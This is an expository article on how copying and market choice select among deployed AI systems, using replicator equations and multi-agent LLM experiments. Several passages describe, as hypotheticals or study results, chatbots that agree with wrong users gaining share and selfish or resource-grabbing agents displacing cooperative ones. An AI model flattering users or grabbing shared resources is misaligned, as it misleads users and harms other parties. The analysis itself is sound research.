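# Selection Without a Learner: Replicator, Price and Multilevel Models of Deployed AI Systems

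## What selection without a learner means

Companies, developers and users copy some AI systems, keep others running and drop the rest. This changes the mix of AI behaviour in the world, and can do so even if no system changes after its release. The process is called selection, a shift in the make-up of a population that occurs because some variants are copied or kept more than others. Selection does not require a learner, which is a system that changes its own parameters or instructions in response to feedback. The mathematics of selection comes from evolutionary biology, and economists have reasoned about firms in the same way since 1950.

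Suppose three chatbots are never updated by their makers. They differ in one trait, the rate at which they agree with a user who is wrong: 10 percent for chatbot A, 20 percent for B and 60 percent for C. Each begins with 100 users, so the average rate across users is 30 percent. Over a year, 40 users switch from A to C and 40 switch from B to C. The counts are now 60, 60 and 180, and the average rate across users has risen to 42 percent, although no chatbot's own rate has changed.

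C's numbers grew by a factor of 1.8 in that year, while A and B shrank to 0.6 of their former size. This factor, called fitness, measures how well a system spreads, not how good it is, so a chatbot that misleads people may have high fitness. The replicator equation calculates future shares from the fitnesses and current shares.

### Lewontin's conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) set out three principles that such a process must satisfy: individuals differ (variation), different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation), and parents and offspring resemble each other in those rates (heredity). The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited formulation. It applies readily outside biology because it requires neither a particular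 mechanism of inheritance nor scarcity. Inheritance can be cultural, for example, and two bacterial strains in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

The AI market resembles the broth, because use has grown so fast that even models that lose share are used more. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives estimates for OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. OpenRouter measures use in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Between January 2025 and July 2026, weekly use of the closed models of four leading US laboratories rose nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 to 13.2 trillion tokens, while their share of the traffic fell from 64 to 23 percent.

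AI deployment meets the variation condition, one of Lewontin's three, because people supply differences between models. Rival firms release their own models, and other developers modify those they can download. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) objects that many models are single, monolithic entities that cannot generate variation by themselves. That is true of one set of weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), but Lewontin's condition concerns the population.

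Heredity is perfect when someone copies a model file and looser when someone alters it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared the metadata of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. However, two models derived from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than they resembled the parent, which suggests that developers alter models quickly and in similar ways. Metadata such as licences and language tags is a rough proxy for behaviour, so the finding is stronger evidence of heredity in labels than in behaviour.

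The best evidence for differential propagation comes from a case in which the models themselves do not learn. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked individual model versions on OpenRouter, whose weights stay fixed after release. The median frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and a year later it retained about 4 percent. Newer versions from other firms gained four fifths of the lost share. OpenRouter buyers can switch models by changing one line of text, but large enterprises with tested integrations probably switch more slowly.

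So Lewontin's conditions hold, at least literally. Scholars dispute whether they hold strongly enough to be dangerous, and the standard population equations require further assumptions. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) derives such equations for lineages of models (a lineage is a variant and everything copied or derived from it). Its assumptions include a stable environment and fitness that does not depend on which rivals are common. According to the paper, these are more plausible for small laboratory populations than for commercial markets.

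### What people copy

Nothing in Lewontin's principles fixes what the individual is. An AI service has several layers, and each has its own copyists.

| Layer | Who copies it | What counts as one more copy |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, or any hosting company if the weights are public | The same file running on another set of chips |
| Fine-tunes and adapters | Developers who retrain a published model, or train a small add-on for it | A new derived model, or another download of an existing one |
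| System prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's messages | Developers, or AI systems that rewrite prompts for them | Another agent running on the text |
| Agent configurations: model, prompt, tools and permissions together | Teams that clone a setup that works | Another installation |
| Habits of choice | Users, by imitation and recommendation | Another person or firm that turns to the same product by default |

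Copying a model's weights does not reproduce the whole service. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examines companies that host identical open weights but differ in price, speed and errors. Buyers respond to these differences and to the surrounding software, search tools and contractual guarantees, none of which comes with a published file. The supply of chips can also limit how many copies of a model run, even when the file is easy to duplicate. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI paused new subscriptions within days of releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its serving capacity.

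Fine-tuned models have the best records of ancestry. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses about 3 million recorded links between parent and child models on Hugging Face, made by fine-tuning, merging, adapters or quantization (compression to a smaller size). Even with these records, "one more copy" is ambiguous. In Laufer and colleagues' data, FLUX.1-dev has the most children, but the most downloaded model is a detector of explicit images. Which model is fitter depends on whether descendants or downloads count as offspring.

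System prompts are the clearest case, because an experimenter can make them the only thing agents inherit. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, work on arithmetic problems. They replaced each agent that went bankrupt with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

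People who copy an agent configuration usually copy its choice of model too. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which uses OpenRouter's internal records, reports that only 35.8 percent of applications used two or more models in the latest month, and that the median application sent all its tokens to a single model.

Habits of choice are the loosest layer. The Marginal Revolution economics blog post *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* describes how a model "reproduces" through them when a satisfied customer buys the next generation, the revenue pays for more of what sold, and other people imitate the choice. The habit is weak on OpenRouter, where 41 to 58 percent of new accounts at five leading providers came back at some point within twelve weeks, but only 6 to 13 percent were still active in the twelfth week.

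### Counting one model with a billion users

The hard case is a single model that serves a very large number of people. If each model counts as one individual, ChatGPT's current model and a failed rival have equal weight, and the count leaves out almost everything of interest about their spread.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, avoid this by defining an individual as a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a large deployment contains many individuals. A lineage, such as a model family, consists of all individuals that share a heritable policy. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year, and offspring are the instances carried into the next cycle. Population size therefore measures computing power and is a poor guide to how many models exist. This definition assumes that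 instances act independently, which Lo and Zhao call an approximation where several instances make up one larger deployed copy.

The population depends on what one counts. Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT's share of users fell below half in June, though it had more than a billion monthly users. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives ChatGPT over four fifths of September's sessions across six chatbots. Different firms made the two estimates, for different months and sets of services, so the gap between them only illustrates how the choice of count can matter.

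According to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, open-weight models had 45.2 percent of requests, 48.4 percent of tokens and 15.3 percent of spending on the OpenRouter marketplace in the week of 13 April 2026. Since January 2024, concentration among model makers (the sum of their squared market shares) had fallen by 26 percent in tokens but risen by 72 percent in dollars. Whether a biologist would see growing diversity or a few lineages taking over therefore depends on which measure they use.

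Agents widen such gaps because their requests consume more tokens. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) puts agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens at 0.3 percent in an early month, when the total was 2.2 trillion, and at more than half by the summer of 2026. Suppose that chatbot A's 60 remaining users all now run agents, and that each consumes ten times as many tokens as any user of the other two chatbots. A then has 20 percent of the users and 71 percent of the tokens. The rate of agreeing with mistakes has risen from 30 to 42 percent when averaged over users, but fallen to 21 percent when averaged over tokens, so whether selection has favoured flattery depends on which average is used.

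The right unit depends on the question. Users or conversations are the units to count when studying what behaviour people meet. Revenue is a better guide to which developers can pay for a successor, and tokens or compute are better for judging how much machine activity carries a trait. The average and the fitness must use the same unit, and it is best to choose it before looking at the data.

Whether an event counts as selection also depends on the unit. Zhang and colleagues found that model versions lose share mainly inside each application that uses them, and little of the loss comes from applications replacing one another. This is selection in a population of model versions, but in a population of applications it is closer to learning, because no variant displaced another and developers changed their setup after looking at a new release.

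### Learners, firms and chance

Real systems learn while people are choosing among them, and both processes can change behaviour in the same direction. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a companion paper by Lo and Zhao, calls selection among existing models or agents Darwinian, or Lamarckian when later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. Gradient training, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step towards a stated objective, is learning; *Task Ecologies* likens it to the development of an organism. Researchers can separate selection from learning by holding every system fixed and checking whether average behaviour still changes. Pilgrim and colleagues ran something close to this test with agents that had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the payment rule. Markets with different rules still produced populations that behaved very differently.

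A firm that studies its usage data and retrains its next model towards what customers liked is optimising on purpose. A firm that launches two versions and keeps the more popular one is still performing selection in the arithmetical sense, with the firm as breeder. Prompt-improvement tools such as PromptBreeder work this way, using a measure of success that somebody has written down. A breeder can state the goal and change it, but in the case of the three chatbots nobody wanted more flattery, and there is no one whose goal could be corrected.

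Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that economists can explain which firms survive without assuming that any of them knew what it was doing. If travellers leave a city on roads picked at random, and only one road has filling stations, an observer can predict that the cars still running at the end of the day will be on that road, even if no driver had foresight. Firms need profit to survive, as the cars need petrol to keep running. *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, builds a full theory on such reasoning. Its firms have routines, which are settled ways of producing, pricing and investing, and the routines of profitable firms spread as those firms grow. Firms also search for better routines when profits disappoint, so the theory includes learners, as AI markets do.

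The remaining rival explanation is drift, in which a variant becomes common by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* points out that variants can reproduce at different rates without the trait being the cause. A neutral control, with copying and variation but no selection, shows how much change luck alone can produce. Pilgrim and colleagues ran one that replaced two of the twenty agents at random in every round. After 25 rounds, an average of only 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages remained, and the largest held 32 percent of the population, though no prompt had any advantage. The market that fined wrong answers replaced only 0.74 agents a round, yet ended with fewer lineages than the control, 5.1. The market that charged for tokens matched the control's turnover and ended with 1.3.

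Drift weakens as the population grows. If each of *N* places in the next period goes to a copy of a randomly drawn member of the present population, a variant's share *p* typically changes by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). For a variant that holds half the population, this is 11 percentage points when *N* is 20 and 0.05 points when *N* is a million. But *N* is the number of independent decisions, which may be far smaller than the number of users. If ten employers each choose one chatbot for 100,000 staff, the chatbots have a million users but *N* is only 10, and chance alone can shift a half share by about 16 points.

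## How shares change: replicator dynamics

In a large population, where luck mostly averages out, the replicator equation gives next month's shares. According to the textbook chapter *Replicator Dynamics*, Taylor and Jonker first presented it formally in 1978, building on the biologist John Maynard Smith's work on animal conflict.

### The equation

Suppose variant *i* holds a share *x*ᵢ of all users, and its fitness is *w*ᵢ, the factor by which its users multiply in a month. The market as a whole grows by the mean fitness *w̄*, which is the sum of every variant's share times its fitness. So a month later the variant's share is

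*x*ᵢ′ = *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / *w̄*,

or old share × fitness ÷ mean fitness.

If three chatbots, A, B and C, have 60, 30 and 10 percent of users and monthly growth factors of 1.00, 1.05 and 1.20, their mean fitness is 0.6 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 1.20 = 1.035. C's share after a month is therefore 10 × 1.20 / 1.035, or 11.6 percent.

| Month | A | B | C | Mean fitness over the next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
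| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 1.035 |
| 1 | 58.0% | 30.4% | 11.6% | 1.038 |
| 4 | 51.2% | 31.1% | 17.7% | 1.051 |
| 10 | 35.1% | 28.6% | 36.3% | 1.087 |
| 24 | 6.3% | 10.2% | 83.5% | 1.172 |

B's user base grows 5 percent a month, but its share peaks in month 4. By then C's growth has raised mean fitness above 1.05, so B is growing more slowly than the market.

Only relative fitness matters, so doubling all three growth factors would leave the shares in the table unchanged. A product can therefore lose share without losing much business. Zhang and colleagues found that the median frontier version still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less than it had soon after launch, because the market had grown about twelvefold.

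Mean fitness cancels out when one share is divided by another. The ratio of C to A starts at 1/6 and grows by a factor of 1.2 a month, so it passes 1 after 9.8 months, and C becomes the largest chatbot in month 10. As long as fitnesses are constant, the ratio of any two shares grows or shrinks exponentially. Its logarithm plotted against time is then a straight line, which gives a simple test of the equation on real data.

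People can switch on any day of the month, so theorists usually work in continuous time. They replace the monthly factor with a growth rate, *f*ᵢ = ln *w*ᵢ, which is 0 for A, 0.049 for B and 0.182 for C. If *n*ᵢ is the number of users of variant *i*, then d*n*ᵢ/d*t* = *f*ᵢ*n*ᵢ. The total number of users, *N*, grows at the mean rate *f̄*, the sum of every *x*ᵢ*f*ᵢ. Differentiating *x*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ/*N* gives two terms: the variant's own growth, *x*ᵢ*f*ᵢ, minus the dilution caused by everyone else's growth, *x*ᵢ*f̄*. Together they make

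d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*).

The left-hand side is the rate of change of the share. For C at the start, it is 0.1 × (0.182 − 0.033), or about 1.5 percentage points a month. With only two variants, the equation becomes d*x*₁/d*t* = *x*₁(1 − *x*₁)(*f*₁ − *f*₂). The share then follows an S-shaped curve, changing slowly near 0 and 1 and fastest at one half.

### Copying instead of reproduction

Users can generate the same equation by copying one another. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, review models in which a person compares results with one other person, picked at random, and may adopt that person's choice. Under the Fermi rule, which borrows a formula from physics, the probability of switching is

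*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*βd*)),

where *d* is how much better the other person is doing. The intensity of selection, *β*, measures how strongly people respond to that difference. If *β* is 0, they toss a coin. If *β* is 1.2, they copy someone who is ahead by 1 in 77 percent of cases. If *β* is very large, they always copy those who do better and never those who do worse.

Users of A and users of C meet at a rate proportional to *x*_A × *x*_C. Under this rule, the difference between the probability that the A user switches to C and the probability that the C user switches to A is tanh(*βd*/2), which is close to *βd*/2 when *βd* is small. With this approximation, C's net gains from all its rivals add up to its share times *β*/2 times the amount by which its payoff exceeds the average. This is the replicator equation, with a growth rate of *β*/2 times the payoff.

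*Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) notes that the match is exact only in the limit of weak selection. For stronger selection the tanh form remains, according to *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts* (2007). Because tanh levels off at 1, a product with a huge advantage spreads barely faster than one with a large advantage. On balance, users still move from the worse product to the better one.

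Actual copying is much noisier. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) had 400 students play a Prisoner's Dilemma for money. Each player earns more by defecting, but two cooperators each earn more than two defectors. The students were placed on virtual grids of 16 players and could see how their four neighbours had done. The fitted *β* was about 1.2, so success did attract imitators. But even when all four neighbours were making the same choice as the player, so that there was no other choice to copy, cooperators switched 28 percent of the time and defectors 25 percent. This is a reason to expect some switching between chatbots that is unrelated to performance and keeps weaker variants in use, although a classroom game is a poor guide to how often companies switch.

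### Rest points, invasion and stability

At a rest point, shares no longer change, so every variant still in use has the mean fitness. If fitnesses are constant and unequal, this happens only when one variant has all the users. Other rest points are possible when a variant's fitness depends on what everyone else is using.

Suppose companies choose between two negotiating agents, one yielding and one stubborn. Two yielding agents earn 2 each, while two stubborn agents reach no deal and earn 0. When a stubborn agent meets a yielding one, it earns 3 and the yielding agent earns 1. Biologists call a game with these payoffs Hawk–Dove, and *Replicator Dynamics* analyzes it. If almost everyone uses the yielding agent, a stubborn newcomer earns 3 while the others earn 2, so it spreads. A rare variant invades when it spreads because it does better than the established one. A yielding newcomer can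 also invade a stubborn population, because it earns 1 while the others earn 0. The shares settle at half and half, where both agents earn 1.5.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can invade once everybody has adopted it. Formally, S is stable if, for every alternative T, either E(S, S) > E(T, S), or the two are equal and E(S, T) > E(T, T), where E(X, Y) is what X earns against Y. The second condition covers invaders that do as well as residents against residents, but worse than residents against invaders. In the negotiating example, neither pure strategy is stable. Tossing a coin to choose between yielding and stubbornness is stable, because every strategy earns 1.5 against the coin-tosser, and the coin-tosser earns more against each alternative than that alternative earns against itself.

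A stable mix of agents can leave users worse off than they could be. Companies would earn 2 each if all of them used the yielding agent, but stubborn agents can invade that population. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) reports a similar problem in a model of how people use AI. People who use AI as a substitute for their own work invade a population that uses it as a complement, and substitution is the only evolutionarily stable strategy under the paper's standard settings. Yet in simulations that began with 10 percent early adopters, the populations that started with complementary use had better results from the eighteenth generation onwards.

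In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model users who copy successful users and AI developers who copy successful developers. Users decide whether to adopt a system and how often to check it, and developers decide whether to make it safe. The model has three possible long-run outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody adopts, unsafe systems in wide use, and safe systems in wide use. Safe systems come into wide use only if penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and checking is easy enough that users do it at least occasionally.

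### Fits to real technologies

The straight-line test works well on at least one case, the replacement of horse-drawn carriages by petrol cars in the early twentieth century. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (Mercure, 2013) reproduces data in which the two shares cross around 1915 and the logarithm of their ratio follows a nearly straight line. A reliable fit needs data from beyond the midpoint of the change, so the pattern is easier to see afterwards than to use for a forecast. The comparison also leaves out trams and bicycles, which competed with both.

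Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2019), in *Dynamic Influence on Replicator Evolution for the Propagation of Competing Technologies*, fitted a replicator equation to the shares of Android and the iPhone from 2009 to 2017. The payoffs changed every quarter with the average price of each kind of phone and with research spending by Apple and by Samsung, the largest Android manufacturer. A computer search chose the coefficients that best matched the first 26 quarters. Sensibly, more research spending raised a phone's payoff and a higher price lowered it. For the last seven quarters, which the search had not used, the typical error was about half a percentage point.

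That is limited evidence that the model can forecast, because it was given the true prices and spending for those seven quarters, which a forecaster would not have. The market had also nearly settled, so a forecast of no change might have done almost as well. A second run, with prices and investment held at their 2009 levels, is more useful. Android still overtook the iPhone but levelled off at a lower share, which suggests that falling prices and rising investment explain part of its lead.

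The best evidence for AI comes from Zhang and colleagues, who estimated a demand model in which a version's share depends on its capability relative to its rivals'. A lead of one standard deviation in capability multiplies a version's share by about fifteen. If no version then improved, the shares would stay at that level. In the replicator equation, by contrast, a constant fitness advantage keeps multiplying the ratio of shares until the rival has almost vanished.

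The pattern after new releases looks more like the demand model. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) followed three releases on OpenRouter in early 2025 and found that use of each new model jumped, then stabilised within a few weeks. Later growth was slower and partly reflected OpenRouter's own growth.

Older versions nevertheless decline much as the replicator equation predicts, with frontier versions losing about 7 percent of their remaining revenue share each week. Zhang and colleagues attribute this steady rate to steady improvement among rivals. In their model, the rate equals buyers' sensitivity to capability, times the share held by alternatives, times the growth of their capability. They tested this formula on twelve uses of AI, from programming to trivia, without fitting it to the declines. A line through the origin relating actual to predicted rates had a slope of 0.96, where 1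 would be perfect. The clear exception was translation, where the formula predicted a loss of about 3 percent a week but none occurred. So an old model's fitness is low mostly because its competitors keep improving, and it would recover if they stopped.

### Where AI markets break the assumptions

The replicator equation assumes a population so large that chance plays no part, so a fitter variant always spreads. Real variants start with few copies, and chance can eliminate them even if they are fitter. Under the Fermi rule with a constant advantage, Traulsen and Hauert's formula gives *k* copies a probability of about 1 − e^(−*βdk*) of eventually taking over a large population. If *βd* is 0.1, that probability is 9.5 percent for a single copy and 99 percent for fifty. The replicator equation is therefore a fair guide for chatbots with an established following but a poor one for a prompt that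 a single developer has just written.

The equation also assumes that the population is well mixed, so that everyone compares the same options and wants roughly the same thing. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), which applies the equation to the decks that players choose in a trading card game, accepts it as a description of shares only if players are similar, meet largely at random and can all see which decks have won. AI buyers are more divided. According to Zhang and colleagues, a frontier version's share of use halves in nine weeks in programming but in about seven months in role-play. Fradkin found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, users left Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but use of DeepSeek and GPT-4o did not obviously fall. The equation can still describe each use separately, with its own fitnesses, but one fitness per model for the whole market is too crude.

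New variants are a bigger problem for the equation, because a share of zero stays at zero and AI markets constantly receive new models. For each of four flagship models, Zhang and colleagues counted between 48 and 74 comparable or better rivals released during its life, more than one every two weeks. Early leaders can lose their dominance quickly. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic, reports that two DeepSeek models accounted for over half of open-model use in late 2024, but that about a year later no open model had more than a quarter.

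Suppose a fourth chatbot, D, joins A, B and C in month 6. It immediately takes a tenth of each rival's users and then grows by a factor of 1.5 a month. D becomes the largest chatbot in month 10, and C never leads, but C still overtakes A in month 10. A new product can therefore upset a forecast of which product will lead the market. A forecast of the ratio between two existing products still holds if the newcomer takes the same fraction of users from each, though the Claude example shows that it may not do so.

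Fitness also changes between releases, through price changes, outages and new features. The ratio of two shares then depends on the sum of the differences in growth rate so far, regardless of their order. If a chatbot's growth rate is 0.1 a month higher than a rival's for six months and 0.1 lower for the next six, the ratio of their shares ends the year where it began. Current fitness alone is therefore a weak basis for a long forecast.

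Imperfect copying can change even the final outcome. The replicator–mutator equation allows for it by including *Q*ⱼᵢ, the probability that a copy of variant *j* is variant *i*. The new share of *i* is then the sum of *x*ⱼ*w*ⱼ*Q*ⱼᵢ over all *j*, divided by *w̄*. If A, B and C are system prompts, and careless editing turns a tenth of each month's copies of C into A, C's own growth factor falls from 1.20 to 1.08, which is still the highest. B dies out as before, but A, the least fit of the three, ends up with 60 percent of the population and C with only 40, because C keeps producing copies of A.

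Switching costs mainly affect how fast shares change. In the Fermi rule, a switching cost can be subtracted from the advantage *d*. If the cost is the same in both directions, users still move on balance towards the better product, but more slowly. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017), which uses a replicator equation for cars, ties the speed of change to how often owners replace their vehicles. The AI equivalent is how often a buyer reconsiders a contract or an integration. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* found that the open model Qwen2.5-72B was still in visible use after its developer had released successors, and suggests existing integrations as a likely reason.

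A worse product can gain share if it is harder to leave than its competitors. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, according to figures in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. They cost about six times as much as open models, which reached some 90 percent of their performance. Switching costs may have contributed to the closed models' share, although some buyers presumably wanted the extra performance. The leading US laboratories later lost share, which suggests that whatever kept buyers from switching was temporary.

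The replicator equation is least reliable when a product has almost no users or almost all of them. In *Evolutionary Consumers Imply Monopolies Exit*, Hummel and McAfee applied it to a monopolist's customers and reached the absurd result that, if customers value the product differently, the most profitable plan is to keep raising the price until nobody buys. This is profitable because people in the model reconsider only after meeting someone who made the opposite choice. When nearly everyone is a customer, such meetings are rare, so overcharged customers stay for years. Hummel and McAfee conclude that the equation may work over short periods, but that real consumers react faster at the extremes.

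The same flaw makes the equation underestimate how fast newly launched products spread. Under the equation, a chatbot that started with 0.1 percent of users and competed against A with C's growth factor would need 38 months to reach half the market. But people hear about new AI models from announcements and benchmark tables, without having to meet a user first, and the models in Fradkin's data reached most of their initial demand within weeks.

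## When success depends on which other agents are deployed

The growth factors of chatbots A, B and C stayed the same whatever else people were using. When fitnesses are constant, mean fitness can only rise. But the earnings of the yielding and stubborn negotiating agents depended on which agent each one met. Frequency dependence means that a variant's fitness depends on which other variants are common. Mean fitness can then fall, even though the better-performing variant gains share at every step.

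### How the average can fall

Suppose many companies run agents that use the same online service. When two agents need it at once, each can hold back or grab. Holding back costs an agent 1 and gives the other agent 2. The payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma in Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*:

| | Against a restrained agent | Against a grabbing agent |
|---|---|---|
| A restrained agent earns | 2 | 0 |
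| A grabbing agent earns | 3 | 1 |

If a share *x* of agents are restrained and agents meet at random, a restrained agent earns 2*x* on average and a grabbing agent earns 3*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 2*x*. The grabbing agent always earns 1 more. If payoffs are monthly growth rates, the replicator equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = −*x*(1 − *x*), so restraint dies out. The average payoff is 1 + *x*, which falls from 2 to 1 as restraint disappears.

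If 90 percent of agents are restrained at first, their share falls to 50 percent in 2.2 months, and the average payoff drops from 1.9 to 1.5. Each company that switches to a grabbing agent does better than the companies that have not yet switched. But once all have switched, they earn 1 each, less than the 1.8 that restrained agents earned at the start.

A change in the rules can reverse the direction of selection. Suppose a contract requires any agent that grabs to pay the other agent 2. A restrained agent now earns 2 whichever agent it meets, and a grabbing agent earns 1, so restraint spreads and the average rises to 2. Tewolde and colleagues tested several such rules on six language models in four games. Without an added rule, all the models defected. The rules that worked best let players make contracts or delegate their moves to a mediator. When the researchers applied replicator dynamics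 to the results, cooperation under the added rules increased further. Repeated play helped much less when partners varied.

### An experiment with 512 users

The largest study of this problem is *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It cites a real case in which crawlers collecting training data for language models sent so many requests that they took small code-hosting sites offline.

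In their simulation, 512 users each pick a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an attitude for an AI assistant. The attitude is a prompt for either a collective or a selfish strategy, worded with synonyms such as "prosocial" and "opportunistic". The model describes a strategy in words and then turns it into a program. The researchers generated 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game. The programs react to events within a game but do not learn from one game to the next.

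The assistants play three games of 20 rounds each and see only how many others cooperated in the previous round. In the public goods game, contributions double and the whole group shares them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes, and a player who does not contribute keeps 1. In the common pool game, players choose whether to harvest a regrowing stock intensively or with restraint.

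In each generation, every user plays four games in random groups, which have 4 members in one experiment and 64 in another. Each user then compares payoffs with one random peer and may copy that peer's model and attitude under the Fermi rule, with *β* = 1 and payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. Selection is therefore gentle. Users copy an equally successful peer half the time, and a peer with the largest possible lead only 73 percent of the time. The model and the attitude each have a 0.25 percent chance of changing at random. The table gives averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations, over 100 runs.

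| Game | Group size | Two most common combinations | Collective users | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | Gemini selfish 27%, Claude selfish 24% | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | GPT selfish 65%, Gemini selfish 16% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | GPT selfish 38%, Claude selfish 31% | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | GPT selfish 80%, GPT collective 7% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | Gemini collective 43%, Gemini selfish 41% | 56% | 91% |
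| Common pool | 64 | Claude selfish 38%, GPT selfish 29% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare is 0 percent at the lowest total payoff a game allows and 100 percent at the highest. In groups of 64, the selfish attitude dominated all three games and welfare collapsed. Welfare in the collective risk game was 23 percent, slightly below the 24 percent a group would score if nobody ever contributed. Luck is unlikely to explain the selfish attitude's dominance, because random changes favour neither attitude, and without selection each would average a share of about half over many runs.

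The attitude prompt only partly predicts behaviour. In the common pool game with groups of 4, 84 percent of users ended up with Gemini, but selection barely favoured one of its two attitudes over the other. Small groups of Gemini assistants managed the stock well under either prompt. In groups of 64, even assistants that all had the collective prompt reached only about half the possible welfare, a problem that a developer would miss by testing the model only in small groups.

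Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups protect cooperation through competition between groups, because a group of four is more likely to consist entirely of collective users. This may not be the main reason, since the results barely changed when each user played sixteen games instead of four, which evens out luck in group membership. Group size also changes the incentives directly. A player who contributes 1 in the public goods game gets back 2 divided by the group size, so the net loss from contributing is 0.5 in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64. A single defector is also much more noticeable among four players, and many of the strategies cooperate only if enough others do.

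Stronger imitation generally left fewer collective users, and large groups did worse at every strength the researchers tried. But the simulated users know how well their peers are doing, have no brand loyalty and pay nothing to switch. Their assistants cannot communicate or recognise one another. The results therefore apply best to large, anonymous groups, and are a poor guide to how fast a real market would change.

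### Pairs and reputations

Cooperation does better when agents can respond to a particular partner. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, simulated populations of 12 agents that played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. All agents in a population used strategies from the same model, but their prompts gave them an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Successful agents replaced others until only one attitude remained. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, the cooperative one won most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt style.

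One of the models was GPT-5.4 Mini, whose selfish strategies had taken over in two of the three games in groups of 64. When it played in pairs under the standard prompt, its aggressive attitude won only 2 percent of runs, because aggressive strategies earned less than half as much as cooperative ones. Much of the difference is probably because an agent in a pair can retaliate against a defector without hurting anyone else, while an agent that stops contributing to a large group punishes all its members. However, the two studies also used different copying rules, and Zúñiga Bolívar does not settle the question.

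Errors weaken this protection. In populations that began two-thirds aggressive, with a 10 percent chance that any move would flip, the aggressive attitude won between 52 and 77 percent of runs. It would have won 67 percent by chance alone, so selection did little to help cooperation.

Reputation can replace retaliation when agents never meet twice. In the earlier study by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, twelve agents started with 10 units each and took turns as donor and recipient. The recipient received twice what the donor gave. Donors saw what the recipient had given its previous partner, what that partner had given before, and so on for up to three steps. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, and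 each of three models had five runs.

On average, cooperation increased among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, cooperation rose and then collapsed in several runs, and with GPT-4o it declined slightly in all five. In the three successful Claude runs, first-generation agents gave away 50 to 54 percent of their resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold below which cooperation cannot get started, but five runs are too few to establish one.

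In a second version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many units held by the recipient. Claude agents did this in 0.06 percent of encounters and ended up richer than without the option. Gemini agents did it in 14 percent and ended up much poorer, so an institution that helps one population can harm another.

It is unclear how much of this was selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. This bias in rewriting could raise or lower generosity even if survival were random. The study had no neutral control, in which six randomly chosen agents would have survived, and Pilgrim and colleagues added one to their own experiment for this reason. Some evidence does point to selection, which favoured more generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run but only two of the best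 GPT-4o run. Deliberate strategy also contributed, since the agents knew the rules of the game and that the best half would survive.

### When users adapt as well

So far, success has mattered only for the AI systems and for the users who copied one another's choice of system. Users can also change how closely they watch a system, and that changes what developers benefit from building.

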